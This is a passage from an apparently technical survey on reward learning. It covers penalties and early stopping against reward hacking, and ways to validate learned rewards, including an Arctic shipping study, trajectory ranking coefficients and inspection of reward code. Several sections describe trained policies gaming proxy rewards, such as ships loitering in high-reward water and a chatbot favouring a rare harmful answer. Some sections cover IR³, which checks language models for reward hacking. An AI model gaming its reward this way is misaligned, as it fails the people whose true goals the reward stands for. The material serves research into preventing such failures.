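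Other methods follow the policy as it changes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares runs of a trusted reference policy with runs of the policy trained on the current reward. The analysis assumes that the true return is a linear function of known trajectory features and that comparing these two policies is nearly as informative as comparing any other pair. Under these assumptions, total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks.

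*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model without new data, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the policy's current behaviour. This improved summaries and chatbot answers. Reweighting cannot correct the reward for behaviour unlike any in the data.

### Keeping the policy near the data

Another remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. This repairs the third step, though how well it works depends on how the penalty measures distance.

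Chatbot developers usually penalise the KL divergence from the model's earlier behaviour. With penalty strength λ, the best policy for a single answer a is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp( r̂(a)/λ )

Suppose λ is 0.1, a harmful answer has a reference probability of one in a million, and every other answer has a learned reward of 0. If the learned reward for the harmful answer is 0.1 × log(1,000,000) ≈ 1.4, the trained model gives that answer half the time. This mistake in the learned reward adds about a millionth to the average error.

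Fluri and colleagues prove that a learned reward with low error can still produce bad behaviour when training includes a penalty. If the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised problem, a low enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, the data are still unsafe if they cover a worst-case policy thinly enough. With a KL penalty, the data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes an earlier proof that when extreme learned rewards are common enough, some policy has a very high learned reward and a low true reward with only a low KL penalty.

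Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtained a stronger guarantee by comparing occupancy measures with the χ² divergence, the average of (ρ_π/ρ_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. They call an imperfect reward a proxy and assume that it has a correlation c above 0 with the true reward on what the reference policy does. For any policy that avoids everything the reference policy never does, they prove

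c × (gain in true reward) ≥ (gain in proxy reward) − √( (1 − c²) χ² )

The gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. Once both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the proxy equals c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times an uncorrelated remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy's average of the remainder cannot exceed √χ². So if c is positive and the proxy's gain exceeds √(1 − c²) · √χ², the true reward must have improved.

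In the one-in-a-million example, the penalty for giving the harmful answer half the time is 0.62 with KL and about 50 with √χ² at the same strength. The learned reward for that answer would have to be about 100 too high to outweigh the √χ² penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise the distance between occupancy measures because small changes to each action can take an agent far from familiar states. In a diabetes treatment simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time kept the actions close to the reference policy's but sent patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives true returns for four simulations, with the traffic and glucose returns in thousands.

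| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the occupancy penalty clearly improved on the reference policy in the glucose simulation. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, and χ² did slightly better than KL. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which nobody could choose without knowing the true reward. The proxies in the table are also hand-written, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewards inferred from demonstrations.

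Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that policies trained with this method still visited some states and actions that the reference policy rarely or never reached. The network that estimated the occupancy ratio had not been trained for long enough, so the penalty was too weak for those states and actions. They trained the network more thoroughly and optimised the policy for the worst-case reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

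This gives a tighter guarantee. Suppose the reference policy splits its time equally between moves with proxy rewards of 1 and −1, and a new policy makes only the moves with a proxy reward of 1. With c = 0.6, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees a true gain of (1 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.33, while Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees 0.6. In experiments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and similar true returns. However, they left out runs that reached situations new to the reference policy, where the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

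### Goodhart's law in decision processes

Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains it geometrically. In a finite decision process, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The return is a linear function on this shape, so each reward corresponds to a direction, and optimising the reward means moving as far as possible in that direction.

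Suppose a robot chooses once between resting, sweeping and mopping. The proxy pays 0, 1 and 0.8 for these, and the true reward is 0, 0.2 and 1. The robot starts by choosing each with equal probability, and training always makes the change that increases the proxy fastest:

| Stage | Rest | Sweep | Mop | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
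| Resting reaches zero | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At first, the robot replaces resting with work, which raises both the proxy and the true return. Once the probability of resting reaches zero, training hits a face of the shape and has to change direction. The robot can then increase the proxy only by replacing mopping with sweeping, which lowers the true return.

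Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop training. They assume that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ, after removing components that cannot affect the ranking of policies. This angle is closely related to the STARC distances. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy and φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, at least one reward within θ of the proxy will fall. They therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its fastest possible rate.

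The angle between the robot's true and proxy rewards is 60 degrees, so training should stop when the gain falls below 87% of the fastest rate. Along the face the gain falls to 19%, so training stops there, with a true return of 0.56. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, and stopping at that point would have lost 0.09 of return if the proxy had been exactly right.

The experiments used grid worlds, trees and random environments of up to 512 states, with proxies made by blending the true reward with another random one. The true return ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of cases. Early stopping prevented every such drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. The researchers could calculate θ because they knew the true reward. In practice someone has to estimate θ, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

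Early stopping prevents the failure at the last step by optimising the learned reward only partway, leaving its errors in place. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about limiting an agent's capabilities. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent does worse by optimising a proxy than by ignoring it, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, optimising the proxy can improve on present performance.

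### Fitting the task instead of the data

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose using demonstrations only to narrow down a set of candidate rewards, rather than to find the single reward that fits best. The candidates are rewards under which the demonstrator does well but not necessarily best. Zhou and Li define a task by which policies are acceptable and how policies rank, and call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one.

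Their method, PAGAR, looks for the policy whose largest regret under any candidate is as small as possible:

minimise over π: max over r in the candidate set of [ max over π′ of J_r(π′) − J_r(π) ]

In practice, it trains two policies and a reward network in turn. The first policy learns to maximize the current reward. Training then adjusts the reward network to widen the first policy's lead over the second, with a penalty if the reward fits the demonstrations too poorly. The second policy, which the user keeps, learns to close the gap.

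For the waiting robot, suppose the candidates pay between 0 and 0.02 for each step of waiting, and the demonstrator goes at once. The result depends on how far the demonstrator may fall short of the best return under a candidate:

| Allowed shortfall | Largest waiting bonus | Policy with the smallest worst-case regret | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | Go at once | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | Wait 40 steps, then go | 0.67 |
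| 1 | 0.02 | Wait 69 steps, then go | 0.50 |

In all three cases the robot reaches the goal, but optimising the 0.02 bonus alone would keep it waiting forever. The smallest set works best here because the demonstrator is optimal for the true reward. With a less skilled demonstrator, allowing no shortfall could exclude the true reward.

Zhou and Li prove that the method finds an acceptable policy under three conditions. The candidate set must contain a task-aligned reward. Under the aligned rewards, the gap between the best policies and the unacceptable ones must be large compared with the differences among the best policies. Some policy close to the demonstrations must also have low regret under every candidate reward, including the misaligned ones. Zhou and Li expect the second condition to hold more often in tasks that simply succeed or fail, and they think it reasonable to assume that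 the expert's policy meets the third. Nobody can verify these conditions from the demonstrations alone, so they suggest starting with a small candidate set and adjusting it based on the results.

The most relevant experiments tested transfer. With ten demonstrations from a maze with one wall, PAGAR learned better policies than three imitation methods in mazes with two or three walls and in a four-room building. It also learned faster from ten demonstrations, or from one, when the maze type stayed the same. On simulated bodies, it mostly reached the same performance as f-IRL in fewer steps, which is evidence that it learns faster but not that its reward is better.

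In offline tests, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the score from 81 to 93 on HalfCheetah, from 107 to 111 on Hopper and from 113 to 121 on Ant, and left it at 108 on Walker2d. The original method's HalfCheetah results varied widely between runs. PAGAR relies less on the second step because no single reward has to be close to the true one, but someone still has to choose a candidate set that contains a suitable reward.

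## Validating a reward when the true one is unknown

Regret and EPIC both require the true reward, which nobody can write down for a ship's captain or a surgeon. In such cases, researchers rely on indirect checks. They can measure how well the learned reward predicts held-out actions, compare routes planned with it to real routes, or train a new policy on it and see whether the policy completes the task. They can also compare the reward's ranking of runs with a person's, or inspect the reward directly. The same reward can do well on one check and badly on another.

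### Predicting held-out actions

For the first check, the researcher sets some demonstrations aside, turns the learned reward into a policy, and averages the log-probability that this policy gives to each action the demonstrator took:

held-out log-likelihood = (1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

If the policy gives two observed actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their average log-probability is −1.39. Since e^−1.39 ≈ 0.25, the policy scores the same as one that gives every observed action a probability of 0.25.

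Measuring likelihood on new demonstrations shows whether a model has only memorised the old ones. But this likelihood depends only on the policy, so a shaped copy of a reward scores exactly the same as the original, and a model with no reward at all can score highest. The likelihood also covers only states that the demonstrators visited.

### Three checks on Arctic shipping

*Does Latent Context Help?*, an August 2026 study of Arctic shipping, applied several checks to the same rewards. The team used position signals from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers through the Canadian Arctic in the summers and autumns of 2016 to 2024. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagons about 7 km wide. At each step, a ship stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring hexagon. Twenty features describe the weather and ice, the ship, and its position relative to its destination. The test set had 833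 voyages by 41 ships that were absent from the training data.

The main comparison was between a linear reward fitted by the maximum-entropy method and a nonlinear neural network reward trained as a classifier. A third model added an input, inferred from each ship's other voyages, meant to capture that ship's preferences. The last column below shows how often, late in training, policies trained from scratch on each frozen reward reached their destinations.

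| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | New policy reaches destination |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of possible moves | −1.90 | 9% |
| Linear reward | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| Nonlinear reward with ship input | −1.62 | 59.2% |
| Nonlinear reward | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| Nonlinear reward with shaping separated | −1.43 | 80.9% |
| Ho and Ermon's classifier | −1.38 | 61.7% |
| Original code for the ship-input method | −1.29 | 35.0% |
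| Behavioural cloning | −1.26 | no reward |
| Transformer (uses the voyage so far) | −0.93 | no reward |
| LSTM (uses the voyage so far) | −0.82 | no reward |

The nonlinear reward raised the typical probability of the captain's actual move to 22%, from 17% with the linear reward. It predicted better for 36 of the 41 ships and avoided the linear reward's worst failures. For one ship, the typical probability was 0.6% with the linear reward (a log-likelihood score of −5.04) and 22% with the nonlinear one (−1.51). Adding the ship input made predictions worse. Most of the apparent differences between ships came from the routes they sailed, and the twenty features already covered the route and the ice. The two best predictors have no reward to optimise.

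The team also tested whether likelihood could detect a difference in preferences. They simulated ships that preferred northerly or southerly routes. At the strongest setting, this preference explained 32% of the variation in behaviour. Yet giving a model each ship's true preference improved its score by only 0.031, because the preference changed the best move in relatively few places. The test used only one training run and ten test ships, but it suggests that a preference can shape whole voyages while barely changing a score averaged over single moves.

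**Resemblance to real routes.** The linear reward was the weakest predictor but produced the most realistic routes, with an average Hausdorff distance of 45.6 km from the real ones. The nonlinear reward's routes were 12 to 14 times too long, with or without the ship input. When the team used the same planning calculation for all three rewards, the routes from the two nonlinear versions were still 947 km and 1,030 km from the real ones.

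A policy that predicts single moves well can still produce bad routes because errors accumulate. The average test voyage took 85 steps. A policy with a 1% chance per step of straying into water that no demonstration covers will do so in 57% of voyages of that length, although errors this rare hardly affect the policy's likelihood.

The linear reward's routes were also worse than their Hausdorff distance suggests. They were only 77% as long as the real ones, and in all six voyages the study maps, they followed the right channel but did not end at the destination. A route that never reaches the destination can still have a Hausdorff distance of just 40 km if it stops 40 km short.

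Comparing how often people and policies succeed is another way to measure resemblance. In the pedestrian task of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), people succeeded in 51.9% of held-out episodes. The models that learned a reward succeeded 8 to 27 percentage points more often, while behavioural cloning succeeded less often than people. The extra success is welcome in a robot that needs to be capable, but it is an error in a model meant to predict pedestrians, because the model leaves out mistakes that people make.

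When new policies were trained from scratch on the linear reward, their success rate rose to 38.5% and then fell to 17.5%, as they learned that staying in high-reward water earned more reward than arriving. The team had merged repeated positions when preparing the data, so the demonstrations contained no examples of a ship waiting. A researcher who stopped training at the peak would have overestimated the reward, because the success rate there was more than twice the final one.

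The nonlinear reward stayed at 59.1%. The best result, 80.9%, came from the original form of adversarial IRL, which separates the reward from the shaping and keeps only the reward. The reward learned by the original code for the ship-input method had the highest likelihood of any learned reward, but results varied widely when new policies were trained on it. In one of three runs, the new policy reached 9.3% of its destinations, about the same as moving at random. Adding a shaping term raised the average from 35% to 43%, so part of the problem was that the reward was hard to learn from.

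Passing this test does not show that a reward captures what captains care about. Ho and Ermon's classifier did about as well as the nonlinear reward, although they designed it to train a policy, not to recover a reward. The test counts only arrival within 512 steps, so a reward for getting closer to the destination might pass it without accounting for ice.

The task also has to be hard enough to separate good rewards from bad ones. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) points out that in poker, even a player who always raises can make money against a random opponent. It therefore also tests agents trained on the learned reward against agents trained on the real winnings.

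The Arctic results come from one simulated environment, one retraining algorithm and a model in which ships choose direction but not speed. The new policies ran under the same dynamics as the demonstrations, so the study did not test whether the rewards transfer to other dynamics. In a second region, the ice-free Gulf of St. Lawrence, the nonlinear reward again predicted best, but its advantage over the linear one was 8.5%, compared with 30% in the Arctic. The study reported no route or retraining tests for the Gulf, so the evidence for the reversal between checks comes only from the Arctic.

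### Agreement with human rankings

People can often say which of two runs is better even if they cannot write a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such judgements into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks a set of runs, the reward ranks the same runs by their return, and the coefficient compares the two orders pair by pair:

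TAC = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Their example is a self-driving car whose reward gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The person and the reward agree on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

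The coefficient is the same whichever neighbouring pair is reversed. Suppose the person's order is safe drive, parked, gamble, crash:

| Reward's order, best first | TAC | What an optimiser chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drive, gamble, parked, crash | 0.67 | Safe drive |
| Safe drive, parked, crash, gamble | 0.67 | Safe drive |
| Parked, safe drive, gamble, crash | 0.67 | Staying parked |

Only the last reward makes the car useless. The first reward is harmless if the car can drive safely every time. If it cannot, the car must either risk a crash or stay parked, and with the returns above it will drive as long as fewer than one drive in six ends in a crash.

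Ranking more runs makes a mistake at the top harder to detect from the TAC. With 12 runs there are 66 pairs, so a reward that reverses only the best two has a TAC of 0.97. With 500 runs, a reward that makes the same mistake has a TAC above 0.9999.

Like EPIC, the coefficient stays the same when a reward is multiplied by a positive constant. Potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged only if the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. For example, if two endless runs have returns of 5 and 4 and start in states where the potential Φ is 3 and 0, respectively, shaping changes their returns to 2 and 4, which reverses their order.

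Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. Participants saw a ranking of 12 runs in a small grid world, where an agent has to find food and water, and then chose one reward function from each of several pairs. Given only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. With the coefficient, this rose to 93%, and their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. A chart of the rankings raised the success rate slightly further, to 95%.

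The ranking came from the task's own score, so the test simulated an expert who never made a mistake. In this grid world, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200, but a larger task may need many more runs to cover the behaviours that matter.

### Rankings or trained policies

Muslimani and colleagues object to judging a reward by the policy it induces, mainly because training takes a lot of compute and designers can end up tuning the reward to one algorithm or environment. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) adds that testing a policy shows only which behaviour the reward ranks highest, while TAC covers the whole ranking if there are many varied runs. Its experiments used long simulations of pandemic policy, insulin treatment and traffic, where training even one policy takes a lot of compute and finding the best one is infeasible.

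The argument is persuasive when training a policy is infeasible. The order of the low-ranked behaviours matters too, because a new policy behaves clumsily at first. But training moves the policy towards the behaviours the reward ranks highest, so ranking mistakes there do the most damage.

The choice of runs is also a problem. The 500 runs in those experiments came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. Such policies have no incentive to exploit mistakes in the learned reward, so their runs may not include the behaviour that a policy trained on the learned reward would adopt. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) instead computed TAC on runs from training. Its method agreed best with the true reward on two of three simulated bodies, but on the third its coefficient was 0.60, compared with 0.88 for an older method.

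### Using the coefficient as a training loss

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the coefficient helps people design a reward themselves. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for the simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander. All of them could see the returns of 15 pairs of runs and which run in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient after every change. Policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

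The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small. With five people, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 are possible only if one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four almost never did. The work was also slow, and even people who had the coefficient made an average of 44 adjustments each.

The team therefore trained reward models to maximise the coefficient directly. TAC itself changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces each agreement or disagreement with a smooth function of the difference in return:

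loss = 1 − average of tanh( α (G_preferred − G_other) )

G is the return under the learned reward, and α controls how sharply the function switches from −1 to 1. The usual alternative is the cross-entropy loss, derived from the Boltzmann model of choice. The two losses differ most when the learned reward strongly contradicts a person's judgement. With α = 1, if the preferred run's return is 2 lower than the other run's, the Soft-TAC loss is 1.96 and the cross-entropy loss is 2.13. If it is 10 lower, the losses are 2.00 and 10.00. Soft-TAC is nearly flat at that point, so one mistaken label hardly affects training, whereas cross-entropy keeps adjusting the reward to fit the label.

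In the limit of very large α, the best reward is provably the same with noisy labels as with clean ones if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. However, the loss in that limit is flat almost everywhere, so practical training has to use a moderate α, for which the guarantee is only approximate.

| Test | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
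| Reacher (robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Only the difference in lap time was statistically significant. In that test, the team learned a single weight for progress along the track from pairs of laps labelled by their times. Training with cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 because wrongly ranked pairs cancelled out the rest, while training with Soft-TAC gave 7.0. In further races, Soft-TAC rewards for aggressive and timid driving produced clearly different styles.

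A reward model trained on TAC should agree with the rankings it was fitted to, so its TAC on those rankings is not an independent check. Muslimani and colleagues therefore again judged the results by training policies. Using TAC for validation as well would require new rankings, preferably of new kinds of behaviour.

### Looking inside the reward

Early attempts to inspect learned rewards used tools from image recognition. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* used saliency maps, which show how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. In one grid world, the true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal block, which it then covered. The map suggested that the learned reward depended only on the image after the move, and the researchers guessed that it was high whenever no goal was visible. They tested this with images made by hand. The learned reward was close to 1 when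 the goal was removed and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent was on one of them.

The learned reward was wrong, but policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a new environment with two goals. In that environment, the learned reward was about 0 at either goal and slightly lower everywhere else, so the best behaviour was the same as under the true reward. The researchers point out that the learned reward would fail if the agent could find an object that removed all the goals.

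In the video game Seaquest, the map showed that the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. Hiding the score made the learned reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it reached 58% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the figure was 41%. Inspection can therefore show what a reward depends on without showing whether a policy trained on it will perform worse as a result. The researchers also warned that finding no fault could give a false sense of security.

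Wehner and colleagues automated the search for comparisons that help explain a learned reward. Their program takes part of a run, generates an alternative from the same starting state, and shows the average reward of each. It favours pairs with similar behaviour but very different rewards, so that a reader can work out what caused the difference. To test how well these pairs explain the reward, they trained a neural network on 800 of them to predict the rewards of unseen runs. The correlation between its predictions and those rewards was at most 0.60, so most of the variation in reward remained unexplained. They studied one learned reward in one grid world and did not test the method on people.

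A more direct approach is to learn a reward that people can read. In *GRACE*, for example, a language model writes reward functions as Python code. *GRACE* scores each function by how well it separates the expert's states from others, keeps the best ones, and gives the language model the states they got wrong so that it can revise the code. The table gives success rates for policies trained on the resulting rewards in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks.

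| Task | True reward | Code reward, 8 demonstrations | Ho and Ermon's method, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The comparison with Ho and Ermon's method is uneven, because its classifier worked from images while the code could read the type and colour of each object directly. The third row is more informative, because policies trained on the matching-door reward succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true one, even though the code rewards separated expert states from others perfectly on held-out data in every task. On four simulated bodies, code rewards did nearly as well as the true reward for Hopper and Ant, but worse than Ho and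 Ermon's method on the humanoid, whose state is a very long list of numbers.

Reading the code reveals faults that can't be seen from a score. For the two-door task, the language model often wrote rewards that ignored the order of the doors. For the ball task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls regardless of where they landed. Its reward for setting a phone's timer gives full reward once the right digits appear, even if the timer has not started, and the code includes a comment to this effect. This is a fault only if the user wanted the timer started, which can't be determined from the code.

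The comments can also be wrong. In the printed reward for Hopper, a comment describes one line as a "bonus" for negative values of the first measurement, but the line adds a negative number, which is a penalty. Together with a later line, it lowers the reward by 2.5 when the value is −1 and by 2 when it is +1. A reader who trusted the comments would think −1 was penalised less than +1. The code also refers to the measurements only by number, so a reader has to know what each one stands for.

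*IR³* first recovered the rewards behind language models trained on five known reward models, to check that the recovery worked. It then interpreted the recovered rewards to look for reward hacking.

### Combining the checks

| Check | What a good result supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood | The reward predicts single choices in familiar states | Whole runs, unfamiliar states and rewards that differ only by shaping |
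| Resemblance to real routes | Planning with the reward produces similar behaviour | Whether the similarity covers what matters, such as arriving |
| Retraining from scratch | A new policy can learn the task from the reward | Goals that the success test ignores, and other dynamics |
| Human rankings | The reward orders the chosen runs as people do | Runs that nobody ranked, and the cost of each mistake |
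| Inspection | The reward depends on sensible features | How the reward's faults affect a trained policy |

Retraining and human rankings work well together. A policy retrained on the learned reward produces the runs that score highest under it, and people can rank those runs alongside the demonstrations. For the linear Arctic reward, the set would include ships that loiter and ships that arrive. People would rank arriving first, but loitering would score highest under the reward, so the two orderings would disagree at the top. It makes sense to examine those top pairs separately, since the overall coefficient could be high despite the disagreement.

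Inspecting a reward can suggest which runs to add. For example, someone who notices that the timer reward ignores whether the timer has started can include a run that enters the digits and stops there. Likelihood takes little enough computation to calculate for every candidate reward, and comparing it with the likelihood under a policy that doesn't use a reward can show what the features leave out. For the Arctic voyages, the models that used the voyage so far predicted much better than any reward, which suggests that captains' choices depended on something missing from the twenty features.

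A reward that passes every check has passed only under the dynamics the researchers tested. At even odds, the two go-or-stay rewards predict the same choices and train the same policy, and these results differ only when the odds change. If a ship will sail in different ice, the researchers need to repeat the retraining and the ranking in a simulation of those conditions.
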